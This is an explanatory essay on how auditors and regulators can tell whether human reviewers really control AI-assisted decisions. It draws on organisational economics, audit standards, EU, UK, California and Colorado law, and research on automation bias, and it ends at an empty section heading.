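# Audit and Enforcement Standards for Human Control of AI-Assisted Decisions

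## What does it mean for a person to hold a decision that an AI system informs?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score, rank and recommend in decisions about jobs, credit, housing, benefits, medical care and liberty. These are consequential decisions because each one changes a person's access to something that matters a great deal to them. Often a member of staff, the reviewer, considers the system's output and then approves, changes or rejects it. Many laws allow AI in such decisions only if the reviewer keeps real control of the outcome. Auditors, standards bodies and regulators can in principle investigate whether the reviewer does, because this is a question of fact about how an organisation works.

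An imaginary benefits office buys an AI system that reads each application and recommends paying or refusing it. The system produces 10,000 recommendations a year, and one caseworker signs each before it takes effect, so on paper a human makes every decision. A full-time caseworker works roughly 1,650 hours a year, which leaves her about ten minutes per file if she does nothing else. If 500 of the recommendations are wrong, whether she holds the decisions depends largely on what happens to those 500, which can't be determined from her signatures alone.

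### Authority on paper and control in practice

Economists described this problem long before offices bought AI systems. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model a superior may overrule a subordinate's proposal whenever she likes. With probability E she learns enough to judge the options, and she then picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. If the subordinate is informed with probability e, the superior can expect

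EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her preferred option, α (above 0 and at most 1) is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. They make up a fraction (1 − E)e of all decisions, although the superior never gave up her right to decide any of them.

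In the benefits office, the caseworker is the superior and the AI system is the subordinate. The system always has a proposal, so e is effectively 1. If the caseworker has time to master one file in ten, E is 0.1 and the system settles 9,000 of the 10,000 cases. If the errors fall evenly across the files, she signs 450 of the 500 wrong recommendations. This can happen even if she is diligent and careful, because in the model rubber-stamping is the sensible policy for someone who lacks the information to do better. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that produce it. The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because their subordinate has a career and preferences, which an AI system lacks. For the benefits office, α has to stand for the fit between what the system's designers tuned it to predict and what the law entitles applicants to receive.

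A person's hold on a decision depends on control over how it is presented, as well as on knowledge. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers retain formal sign-off. If the caseworker's screen shows "refuse: undeclared income" above a single confirm button, and the payslips are two menus away, the system has made much of the decision before she starts.

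A decision right is the recognised authority to decide a matter, together with the practical ability to decide it differently from what a system proposes. A reviewer has substantive control if her own judgement can change outcomes and does so when the case calls for it. Her control is nominal if she formally approves outcomes that the system determines in practice.

### The parts of a decision right

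*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions describe the person. An auditor also needs to know what the organisation supplies or withholds, so it helps to divide a decision right into six parts.

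*Authority* means that the office's rules recognise the caseworker as the person who may settle the claim. She loses it if an internal instruction requires her to follow every fraud flag. In *Human Agency in Decision-Making Systems*, Wagner gives the example of a border police officer who receives a tip from software that screens passenger records. The officer may be free in theory to ignore the tip, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely, partly because the police use the searches to test the software. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", because a person must carry out the search but the software in effect determines who is searched. The account of police practice rests partly on conversations with people who know the field, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

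*Information* requires three things, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats as separate preconditions for monitoring: the relevant cue must be available, the person must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. If the system misreads a scanned payslip and the screen shows only the resulting figure, she can't spot the mistake however carefully she looks. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, adds that an approver must be able to see objections and request further checks.

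*Time* limits how much of that information she can use. Wagner cites an average of 12 seconds, from the EU border agency Frontex, for a border guard to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The caseworker has much longer, at ten minutes, but she has less time for the decision if the office also asks her to answer the telephone.

*Competence* means knowing benefits law and how this particular system goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues leave it out of their definition because it works through the other conditions, since a competent person is more likely to know what is going on and to act on it. It still deserves a separate entry in an audit because an office can recruit and train for it.

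*Freedom from penalty for disagreeing* is easy to remove by accident. For example, agreeing might take a caseworker one click, while disagreeing requires a written justification and puts her behind on her weekly clearance target. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let an output stand when they doubt they can explain the override well. They consider this effect plausible but did not measure it. They also expect accountability to make reviewers more attentive, so a duty to give reasons could either discourage warranted overrides or improve review. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

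*Power to change the outcome* means that her decision takes effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. The caseworker in the benefits office would have a pseudo-option if she could mark a claim "pay" but a nightly batch process then restored the refusal. A real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is not a pseudo-option. There is some evidence that this part affects the others. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are people's impressions of their own position, but they suggest that someone who cannot change an outcome may also stop feeling that she understands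 it.

Losing any one part can leave the caseworker signing for decisions she does not hold. Each part also comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Wagner's rule of thumb is that an operator who only very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. That seems too strong. If a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 recommendations, a flawless caseworker would change 5 percent of the recommendations. If the provider improved the system until it made 50 errors, she would change 0.5 percent without having lost any agency. Rare disagreement is a reason to look further, since either an excellent system or an absent reviewer could produce it.

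### Gates and switches

People often describe human involvement loosely, as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, which makes her a constitutive part of the process, or a gate. She is on the loop when the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, modify or override them, which makes her role corrective, like a switch.

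The benefits caseworker is a gate, because nothing goes out until she signs. If the office changes the software so that each recommendation takes effect after 48 hours unless she stops it, she becomes a switch, though her screen and job title may stay the same. If she then falls ill, the system's recommendations take effect without her review, whereas under the old design no decisions would go out. An influential scale of automation levels treats this change as a single step, from a computer that acts if the human approves to one that allows a limited time for a veto. Baum and Laux regard it as a change in kind. Whether she is a gate or a switch also depends on the process examined, since an office could well make her a gate for refusals and a switch for payments.

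Corrective roles differ in their timing. In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before an individual decision takes effect, even if decisions wait a week for batch review. In the asynchronous mode, she reviews decisions after they take effect and changes how the system treats later cases. For example, a team leader might read a monthly sample of refusals and have the provider adjust a threshold. In the anticipatory mode, she sets limits before the system runs and revises them as results come in. The head of the office might rule that the system may never recommend refusal for an applicant without a fixed address. Only synchronous intervention allows a person to correct a wrong decision about a particular applicant before it takes effect.

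None of this settles whether the person does the job well. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate "however routine", but Baum and Laux say that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgement is not overseeing anything. They reserve the term "human oversight" for a corrective role whose holder has the preparation and the position to reduce risk substantially. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for the measures by which people monitor, interpret, override or stop a high-risk system. On Baum and Laux's account, a well-prepared person acting as a switch may protect applicants better than a perfunctory gatekeeper. Sterz and colleagues define oversight more broadly, as supervision of a system by at least one person who typically has authority to influence it, which does not obviously exclude a gatekeeper. In practice the same caseworker may have to fill both roles. Baum and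 Laux accept this but warn that she is then supervising a process that she is part of, and they recommend an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

Their taxonomy also distinguishes between reviewers who form their judgement independently of the system and those who form it through the system. The test is whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement by other means. A caseworker who reads the application before she sees the recommendation probably could. One who has learned what a suspicious claim looks like from three years of the system's flags may not be able to, even when she overrules the system.

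The two causal roles leave different records for an auditor. A gate produces a signature in every case, so an auditor cannot learn anything about control from the number of signatures. A switch produces a record only when someone intervenes, so a month without records may mean that the overseer watched carefully and found nothing wrong, or that nobody was watching.

### What an audit is

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard vocabulary for checks of this kind. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils requirements fixed beforehand. *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices,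 identifies three parties to an audit: the auditor, the party responsible for the matter under examination, and the intended users of the result. The auditor measures the subject matter against criteria, gathers sufficient and appropriate evidence, and gives an opinion or conclusion.

The result of an audit can depend on its criteria. If the benefits office only has to show that a human approves every decision, the 10,000 signatures are enough and the audit ends quickly. But the signatures are nearly worthless as evidence that the caseworker corrects wrong recommendations. To assess that, the auditor needs case files, system logs, interviews and perhaps a test. INTOSAI asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable and objective, and that users be able to see them.

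Audit conclusions also vary in strength. Under reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor states positively that the subject matter does or does not comply. Under limited assurance, the auditor says only that nothing came to light to suggest non-compliance. INTOSAI also separates attestation engagements, in which the responsible party measures itself and the auditor examines the result, from direct reporting, in which the auditor does the measuring. An office that reports its own figures on caseworker corrections and has them checked is in an attestation engagement.

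An algorithmic audit applies this procedure to an AI system or its use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports a narrow conception, in which auditors feed a system different inputs and assess its outputs, and a broad one that includes governance and documentation. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) notes that an audit can examine a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. A decision right involves all three, which makes the choice of evidence especially demanding. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take from aerospace the rule that evidence must come from the same level as the requirement, so testing for a fault of the whole system requires testing the whole system. By that rule, measuring the benefits model's accuracy cannot show that the caseworker controls the outcome.

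### Who performs the audit

ISO/IEC classify auditors by their relation to what they audit. An organisation that examines itself performs a first-party audit, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. A customer or another body with a user's interest performs a second-party audit, as the benefits office would if it inspected the company that sold it the system. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Even in an internal audit, auditors must have no responsibility for what they audit, according to the ISO wording given in *Audit*, a reference page of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA).

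Regulators do not fit neatly into either the second-party or the third-party category. ISO/IEC includes regulators that implement product legislation among its examples of second parties, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits. In practice, regulators differ from private auditors because they often have the legal power to compel an office to hand over records that a private auditor could obtain only by agreement.

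Auditors described as "third party" also differ in who pays them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by their independence. Organisations that review themselves rank lowest, followed by those that use another team under the same management, and then by outside firms that the audited body pays. The highest rank goes to an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who can enforce a right of access. The paper places most third-party algorithmic audits at the level where the audited body pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers developers of the most capable AI systems, calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs. It also warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. An audit of the benefits office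 in January may provide little evidence about the caseworker's position after a software update in March.

### Conformity assessment, certification and impact assessment

ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. Audits, testing and inspection are among the ways to provide it. The AI Act uses the term for a legal procedure that shows whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The provider, which develops the system, is responsible for this procedure, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) points out that providers may often carry it out themselves. ISO/IEC call the resulting statement of conformity a declaration if an organisation makes it about its own product, and certification if an independent third party makes it. An impact assessment forecasts whom a system might harm and how. The Act requires some deployers,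 the organisations that use a system, to assess its impact on fundamental rights.

| Check | Who would perform it in the benefits example | Usual timing | What it could say about the caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The office's internal auditors, an outside firm, the national audit office or a regulator | After a period of use | Whether she controlled outcomes, if the criteria ask that |
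| Conformity assessment under the AI Act | The provider, or in some cases an outside body | Before sale or first use | Whether the product's design allows a person to oversee it |
| Certification | An independent third party | After an assessment, with later checks to keep it valid | Whether a product or management process meets a standard |
| Impact assessment | The office, as deployer | Before use | What harm her review should prevent, and how |

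## What do current laws require of the human decision-maker?

The benefits office's auditor would naturally look for audit criteria in the laws that give the caseworker's role legal significance. Under those laws, human involvement can be a threshold, so that a decision with enough of it falls outside the rules on automated decisions. It can also be a remedy, so that someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask a person to review it. The European Union (EU), the United Kingdom and California use it in both ways, while Colorado's new Act relies mainly on the remedy. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act instead make human oversight a duty for high-risk systems.

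The difference matters when a review is perfunctory. If the review was a remedy, one applicant has not received the proper review she was legally entitled to. If human involvement was a threshold, the organisation has been breaking rules it thought did not apply, possibly in thousands of cases.

### The word "solely" in the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the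 decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

Under guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party revised in February 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board later replaced, thereby rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a signature would be enough to escape the article. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Working Party also advised organisations to record, in their data protection impact assessment, how far a human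 is involved and at what stage.

The caseworker at the benefits office has the authority and competence to change any recommendation, but she has not considered all the relevant data in the 9,000 cases she signs without mastering the file. Under the guidelines, the office may therefore be making solely automated decisions in nine cases out of ten, and its records would not show which cases those are. The Board has endorsed the guidelines, but they do not bind courts.

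### SCHUFA and the decision made upstream

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that left the final step to its customers. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to banks and other firms. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

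The Court disagreed in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bank would owe the applicant an explanation but usually not know how the score was produced, while SCHUFA would know but would not have to explain it to her.

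The judgment shifts an auditor's attention from who signs a decision to how closely decisions follow scores. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient. An auditor can check for this pattern in a lender's records without asking loan officers about their reasoning. But the Court set no percentage above which a lender "draws strongly" on a score, and close agreement alone cannot show that loan officers exercise no judgement. The judgment also concerned a score calculated by one organisation and used by another. If a bank calculates its own scores, the question is again whether its loan officers actually influence the result.

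### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has moved from a general prohibition towards permission with safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated when people had "no meaningful human involvement" in it. For most kinds of data, an organisation may now take significant decisions without such involvement. It must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

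The new wording puts the idea behind the EU guidelines into the statute, but without their detail. Article 22A does not define "meaningful" or mention authority, competence or evidence. It requires anyone applying the test to consider one named factor, the extent to which the decision was reached through profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that treat particular kinds of case as having, or lacking, meaningful human involvement.

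The consequences of failing the test depend on the data involved. If the benefits office decides ordinary claims and the caseworker's involvement is found not to be meaningful, the office owes claimants the safeguards. A claim for a disability benefit involves health data, for which Article 22B generally forbids solely automated decisions. The exceptions are decisions made with explicit consent, and decisions that a contract or the law calls for and that also meet a test of substantial public interest. In disability claims, the quality of the caseworker's review could therefore determine whether the office needs one of these exceptions to act lawfully.

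### California's three elements

California's privacy regulations contain a more precise threshold. They cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which they define as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business "substantially replaces" human decision-making if it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement in turn has three elements, and a decision needs all of them to fall outside the rules. As Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets them out, the reviewer must:

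- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The regulations cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, have personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A covered business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain on request how it used a person's data, and let people opt out. It can instead let people appeal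 to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from the opt-out requirement.

The second element, analysis, is the hardest to establish. A business can establish authority with a job description and knowledge with a training course, but it can establish analysis only through what the reviewer does with each file. The definition does not mention how often the reviewer changes a decision, so one who understands the output, reads the file and agrees every time would satisfy it. Her record might look the same as that of a reviewer who would fail because she opens the file, only glances at the score and agrees.

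### What an untested exemption rewards

In all three places, an organisation has fewer legal duties if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. Taft reads the California rule as encouragement to keep a human critically "in the loop". This incentive is sensible if somebody checks the human's contribution, because it spares organisations whose reviewers exercise real judgement from paperwork designed for organisations without such review. Without those checks, an organisation can avoid the same paperwork by claiming that its reviewers have control they lack.

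Suppose an employee at a lender signs recommendations and has the same workload as the caseworker. Spending ten minutes on each file is a full-time job, while spending one minute takes about 167 hours a year, a tenth of the time. Either way she signs 10,000 files, and if nobody looks further, the lender avoids the same notices, opt-outs and explanations. The faster review saves nine-tenths of a salary every year. Even if discovery cost the lender ten times that salary, the faster review would still be cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 9 percent a year. This calculation leaves out what the lender loses by refusing good customers, which gives it some reason to want careful review. A benefits office has less of that reason, because the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

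The exemption also lets a California business that decides its reviewers are sufficiently involved skip the notice that would tell applicants about the technology and the human's part in the decision. As a result, the applicants most likely to dispute the claim of human involvement may never learn that the business relied on it.

Business groups have asked for such exemptions where a legislature has not provided one. In comments on Colorado's rules, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the state to confirm that a person who reviews an output and exercises independent judgement does not trigger the law, even if she frequently agrees with the system. It wanted the test to be whether reviewers have the practical ability and authority to override the system, "not whether they routinely do so". In its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA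 asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a human retains full decision authority.

The Chamber is right that frequent agreement does not prove rubber-stamping, but the evidence it proposed is weak. It suggested that businesses could demonstrate meaningful involvement through documented review processes, override capabilities and training programmes, all of which the lender with the one-minute review could produce. Both submissions show that companies would like the test to depend on capacities they can document in advance, though neither is evidence that any company fakes human review.

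### Colorado's different trigger

Colorado's legislature chose a threshold that does not depend primarily on the human decision-maker. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It repealed and replaced the state's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, before that law took effect. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that the Act dropped the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes. The remaining requirements are mostly disclosure, correction of data and human review after the decision.

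Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the duties apply when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count, nor do tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review.

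A reviewer's signature therefore does not take a decision outside the Act. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that there is "no categorical human-review exception". If the lender's system recommends refusal and the employee refuses after reading the recommendation, the Act probably applies whether she spent one minute or ten. California's test might exempt the ten-minute review but not the one-minute review, so someone has to establish which took place. But under Colorado's approach, a lender that pays for careful review of every file gets little legal credit for it.

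The Act has wide gaps in coverage. Its list of covered domains includes public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law's cover letter of 6 October states that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The Act would therefore cover a private lender in Denver but not a public benefits office there. It also excludes technologies used for fraud prevention and exempts most health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers.

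### The review that Colorado owes

After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision, the part that the system played in it and the person's rights. She may then ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The Colorado General Assembly defines this as review by someone whom the deployer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must:

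- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training to conduct the review;
- "not default to the system output"; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, its categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

This is the fullest statutory description of a reviewer in the four jurisdictions. The term "primary evidence" is useful because it directs the reviewer to the payslip itself when the system has produced only a figure taken from it. The last requirement depends on the developer, which must supply instructions for human review where applicable but need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

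Reviewing refusals only on request also reduces the reviewer's workload. If the lender refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants and 5 percent of those refused ask for review, she has 150 files, and a tenth of a full-time post gives her more than an hour for each. No one reviews the other 2,850 refusals. People who were wrongly refused may be more likely to ask, but only if they can tell from the disclosure that something went wrong.

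Deployers owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law had required human review on appeal where technically feasible, and a feasible review can still cost more than a company wants to spend. The effect of the new limit depends heavily on who has to prove what, which the legislature left to the attorney general's rules.

### From the August draft to the adopted rules

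The attorney general's Department of Law published draft rules on 11 August 2026. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, summarises their standard for reviewers. The reviewer would be independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible, understand the subject at a level that matches the stakes, and be trained in accurate and objective decision-making. The deployer would have to shield the reviewer from managerial pressure. The reviewer could not use ADMT to help conduct the review, so a company could not answer a complaint about one system with the output of another.

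The Act requires deployers to keep records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years, but its examples are version identifiers, changelogs and notes on mitigation, which describe the system and not the reviewer. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft called for records of the reviewer's qualifications, the evidence considered, the decision and the written justification. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required disclosures to describe accurately the roles of the system and any human reviewers. One model disclosure to a student says that a human reviewer "verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. Once an organisation has made such a statement in writing, an investigator can compare it with the file.

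The Colorado Department of Law had not yet settled how to interpret "materially influence". Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions for comment. The broader version would treat an output as de minimis only if its effect on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental. The narrower version would treat it as de minimis if it was not a substantial factor, which could be the case if independent information played a significantly larger role. Both versions would presume material influence if an output about the person concerned agreed with the final decision and either reached the decision-maker or screened what reached her.

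The versions differed most in how a deployer could rebut the presumption. Under the broader version, the deployer could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before she could see the output, had never viewed the output, or had decided against it. Timestamps and logs can establish most of these facts. Under the narrower version, the deployer could show that she had independently reviewed other substantial information, that this information supported the outcome, and that she had the authority and expertise to decide. This test is close to California's and much harder to verify, because a reviewer who has already seen "refuse" may be influenced by it when she reads the rest of the file. According to Byte Back, deployers would find it easier to escape the Act under the narrower version.

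Under both versions, if the system recommends approving a loan and the employee refuses it, the presumption does not arise because the output does not match the outcome. The applicant may then have no right to review under the Act, even though the employee's decision left her worse off than the system's recommendation would have.

The revised draft of 6 October has a standard closer to California's but keeps a rebuttable presumption, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). It also changed the standards for reviewers, so the Department's original August wording is not a reliable guide to the final text. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

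The Department adopted final rules on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors relevant to commercial reasonableness include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines to provide review must support its decision with specific evidence. Companies control some of these factors, so without this requirement a lender that employs nobody qualified to review its refusals could cite the shortage as its reason for not reviewing them.

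Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that, under the adopted rules, an AI output may count as materially influencing a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if it filters or narrows the information she considers, or if the organisation uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. In the firm's example, a hiring manager mainly interviews the candidates whom an AI tool has ranked highest. The rankings may have materially influenced the outcome even though the manager makes the final choice. The firm still advises employers to document how people evaluate AI outputs, in case they need to show that a decision was made independently. Employers in Colorado therefore still have an incentive to claim human control, though a weaker one than in California.

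### When Colorado's rules will bite

The adopted rules become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement may start later because xAI, an AI developer, has challenged the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after adoption to ask the court to block the Act. If that period began on 19 November, it would end on 17 December. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

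Even without the lawsuit, a deployer would face a modest risk of inspection. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give notice and 60 days to fix a violation, unless a cure is impossible or the violation is knowing or repeated. The obvious cure for a rubber-stamped review is to redo it properly. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the Department of Law in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the Act would require 0.4 of a full-time post. The Department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations come into compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this policy does not define those terms or bind future enforcement.

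### What records can verify

The four legal tests overlap, but they differ greatly in how much an auditor can check. The table shows what each test requires of the human and what an auditor could establish from an organisation's records.

| Element | EU: GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | UK: Article 22A | California | Colorado's Act | Can records verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function of the human | Threshold and remedy | Threshold and remedy | Threshold; an appeal can replace the opt-out | Remedy on request, if commercially reasonable | Yes: workflow, requests and refusals of review |
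| Authority | To change the decision | Not specified | To make or change the decision | To approve, modify or override | Yes: delegations, software permissions, changes that took effect |
| Competence | Enough to change the decision | Not specified | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has training to conduct the review | Partly: training records and test results |
| Evidence considered | All the relevant data | Not specified | The output and other relevant information | Primary evidence, plus information about the output | Partly: logs show what she opened |
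| Judgement | More than a token gesture, with actual influence on the result | "Meaningful" involvement, in light of the extent of profiling | Reviews and analyses | Does not default to the output | Not directly: largely a state of mind |

Authority is the easiest element to check if the auditor looks beyond the job description. She can find a case in which the reviewer changed a recommendation and confirm that the applicant received the changed decision. If a nightly process restored the original refusal, the software log should show it.

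Auditors can only partly check whether a reviewer is competent and whether she considered the evidence. A certificate shows that she attended a course, and a test can show what she learned there, but neither shows that she applied it to a given file. A log may show that she opened a payslip for 40 seconds, but not whether she compared it with the figure on her screen. Written reasons help if they mention facts that appear only in the primary evidence, but much less if they repeat the system's explanation or come from a template.

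"Does not default to the system output" is the hardest phrase to verify and probably the most important. Two reviewers can agree with the same recommendation, one after weighing the evidence and the other out of habit, and leave identical records. A pattern over many files can be evidence of habit, but only if the auditor knows which recommendations were wrong. A judgement the reviewer recorded before seeing the output is better evidence, so that item in Colorado's August proposal deserves attention even though the Department offered it for a different purpose.

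Some parts of a decision right are missing from the table. None of the four texts mentions time for review, and none protects a reviewer from being penalised for disagreeing, although Colorado's August draft addressed managerial pressure. The lender could give its employee full authority, a training certificate and access to every payslip, but only one minute to review each file.

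## Do people who review AI outputs control the decisions?

Experimenters can measure whether reviewers default to a system's output, which is hard to tell from an organisation's files. They know which outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors, so they can tell whether a reviewer follows only good advice or any advice. In their studies, reviewers catch some wrong outputs and accept many others, in proportions that vary widely with the task, the person and the working conditions.

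Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with AI recommendations. That figure includes agreement with correct recommendations, which is not a failure. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change or reject, is a better measure of control.

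### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on incorrect advice. If the benefits system misses a forged payslip, the caseworker may miss it too. If the system wrongly reports undeclared income, she may refuse a valid claim because she overlooks signs of the error or because she trusts the system over her own judgment.

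Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks the evidence. A score or verdict that she sees first pulls her own estimate towards it, and she reads the evidence from that starting point. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites older research in which incorrect computer prompts made readers of medical scans miss cancers that they had identified correctly without help. It also describes an earlier experiment led by Gaube, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy whatever the label. Part of the problem therefore comes from receiving a wrong answer from any source, so telling reviewers to distrust computers would not remove it.

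Reviewers become less alert when errors are rare. If 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and each file takes ten minutes, the caseworker sees an error roughly every three hours. If the provider cuts the errors to 50, she sees about one a week and has much less reason to stay alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating human overseers may become harder and more expensive for organisations as AI systems become more reliable.

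Heavy workloads make these problems worse because accepting an output is usually the quickest option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Some reviewers notice an error but let it stand. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may not override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. If a caseworker overrides a correct recommendation, the mistake is hers alone, whereas a wrong recommendation that she approves is also the fault of the system and the office that bought it.

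The opposite error, rejecting good advice, can do more damage than it seems. Suppose the caseworker rejects 30 percent of the 500 wrong recommendations and only 5 percent of the 9,500 correct ones. She fixes 150 errors but introduces 475, so the office ends the year with 825 wrong decisions instead of the 500 it would have had if she had approved everything. Her override rate, the share of all outputs that she changes or rejects, would be about 6 percent, which might look healthy to an auditor who did not know which changes were right.

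### Experiments with known errors

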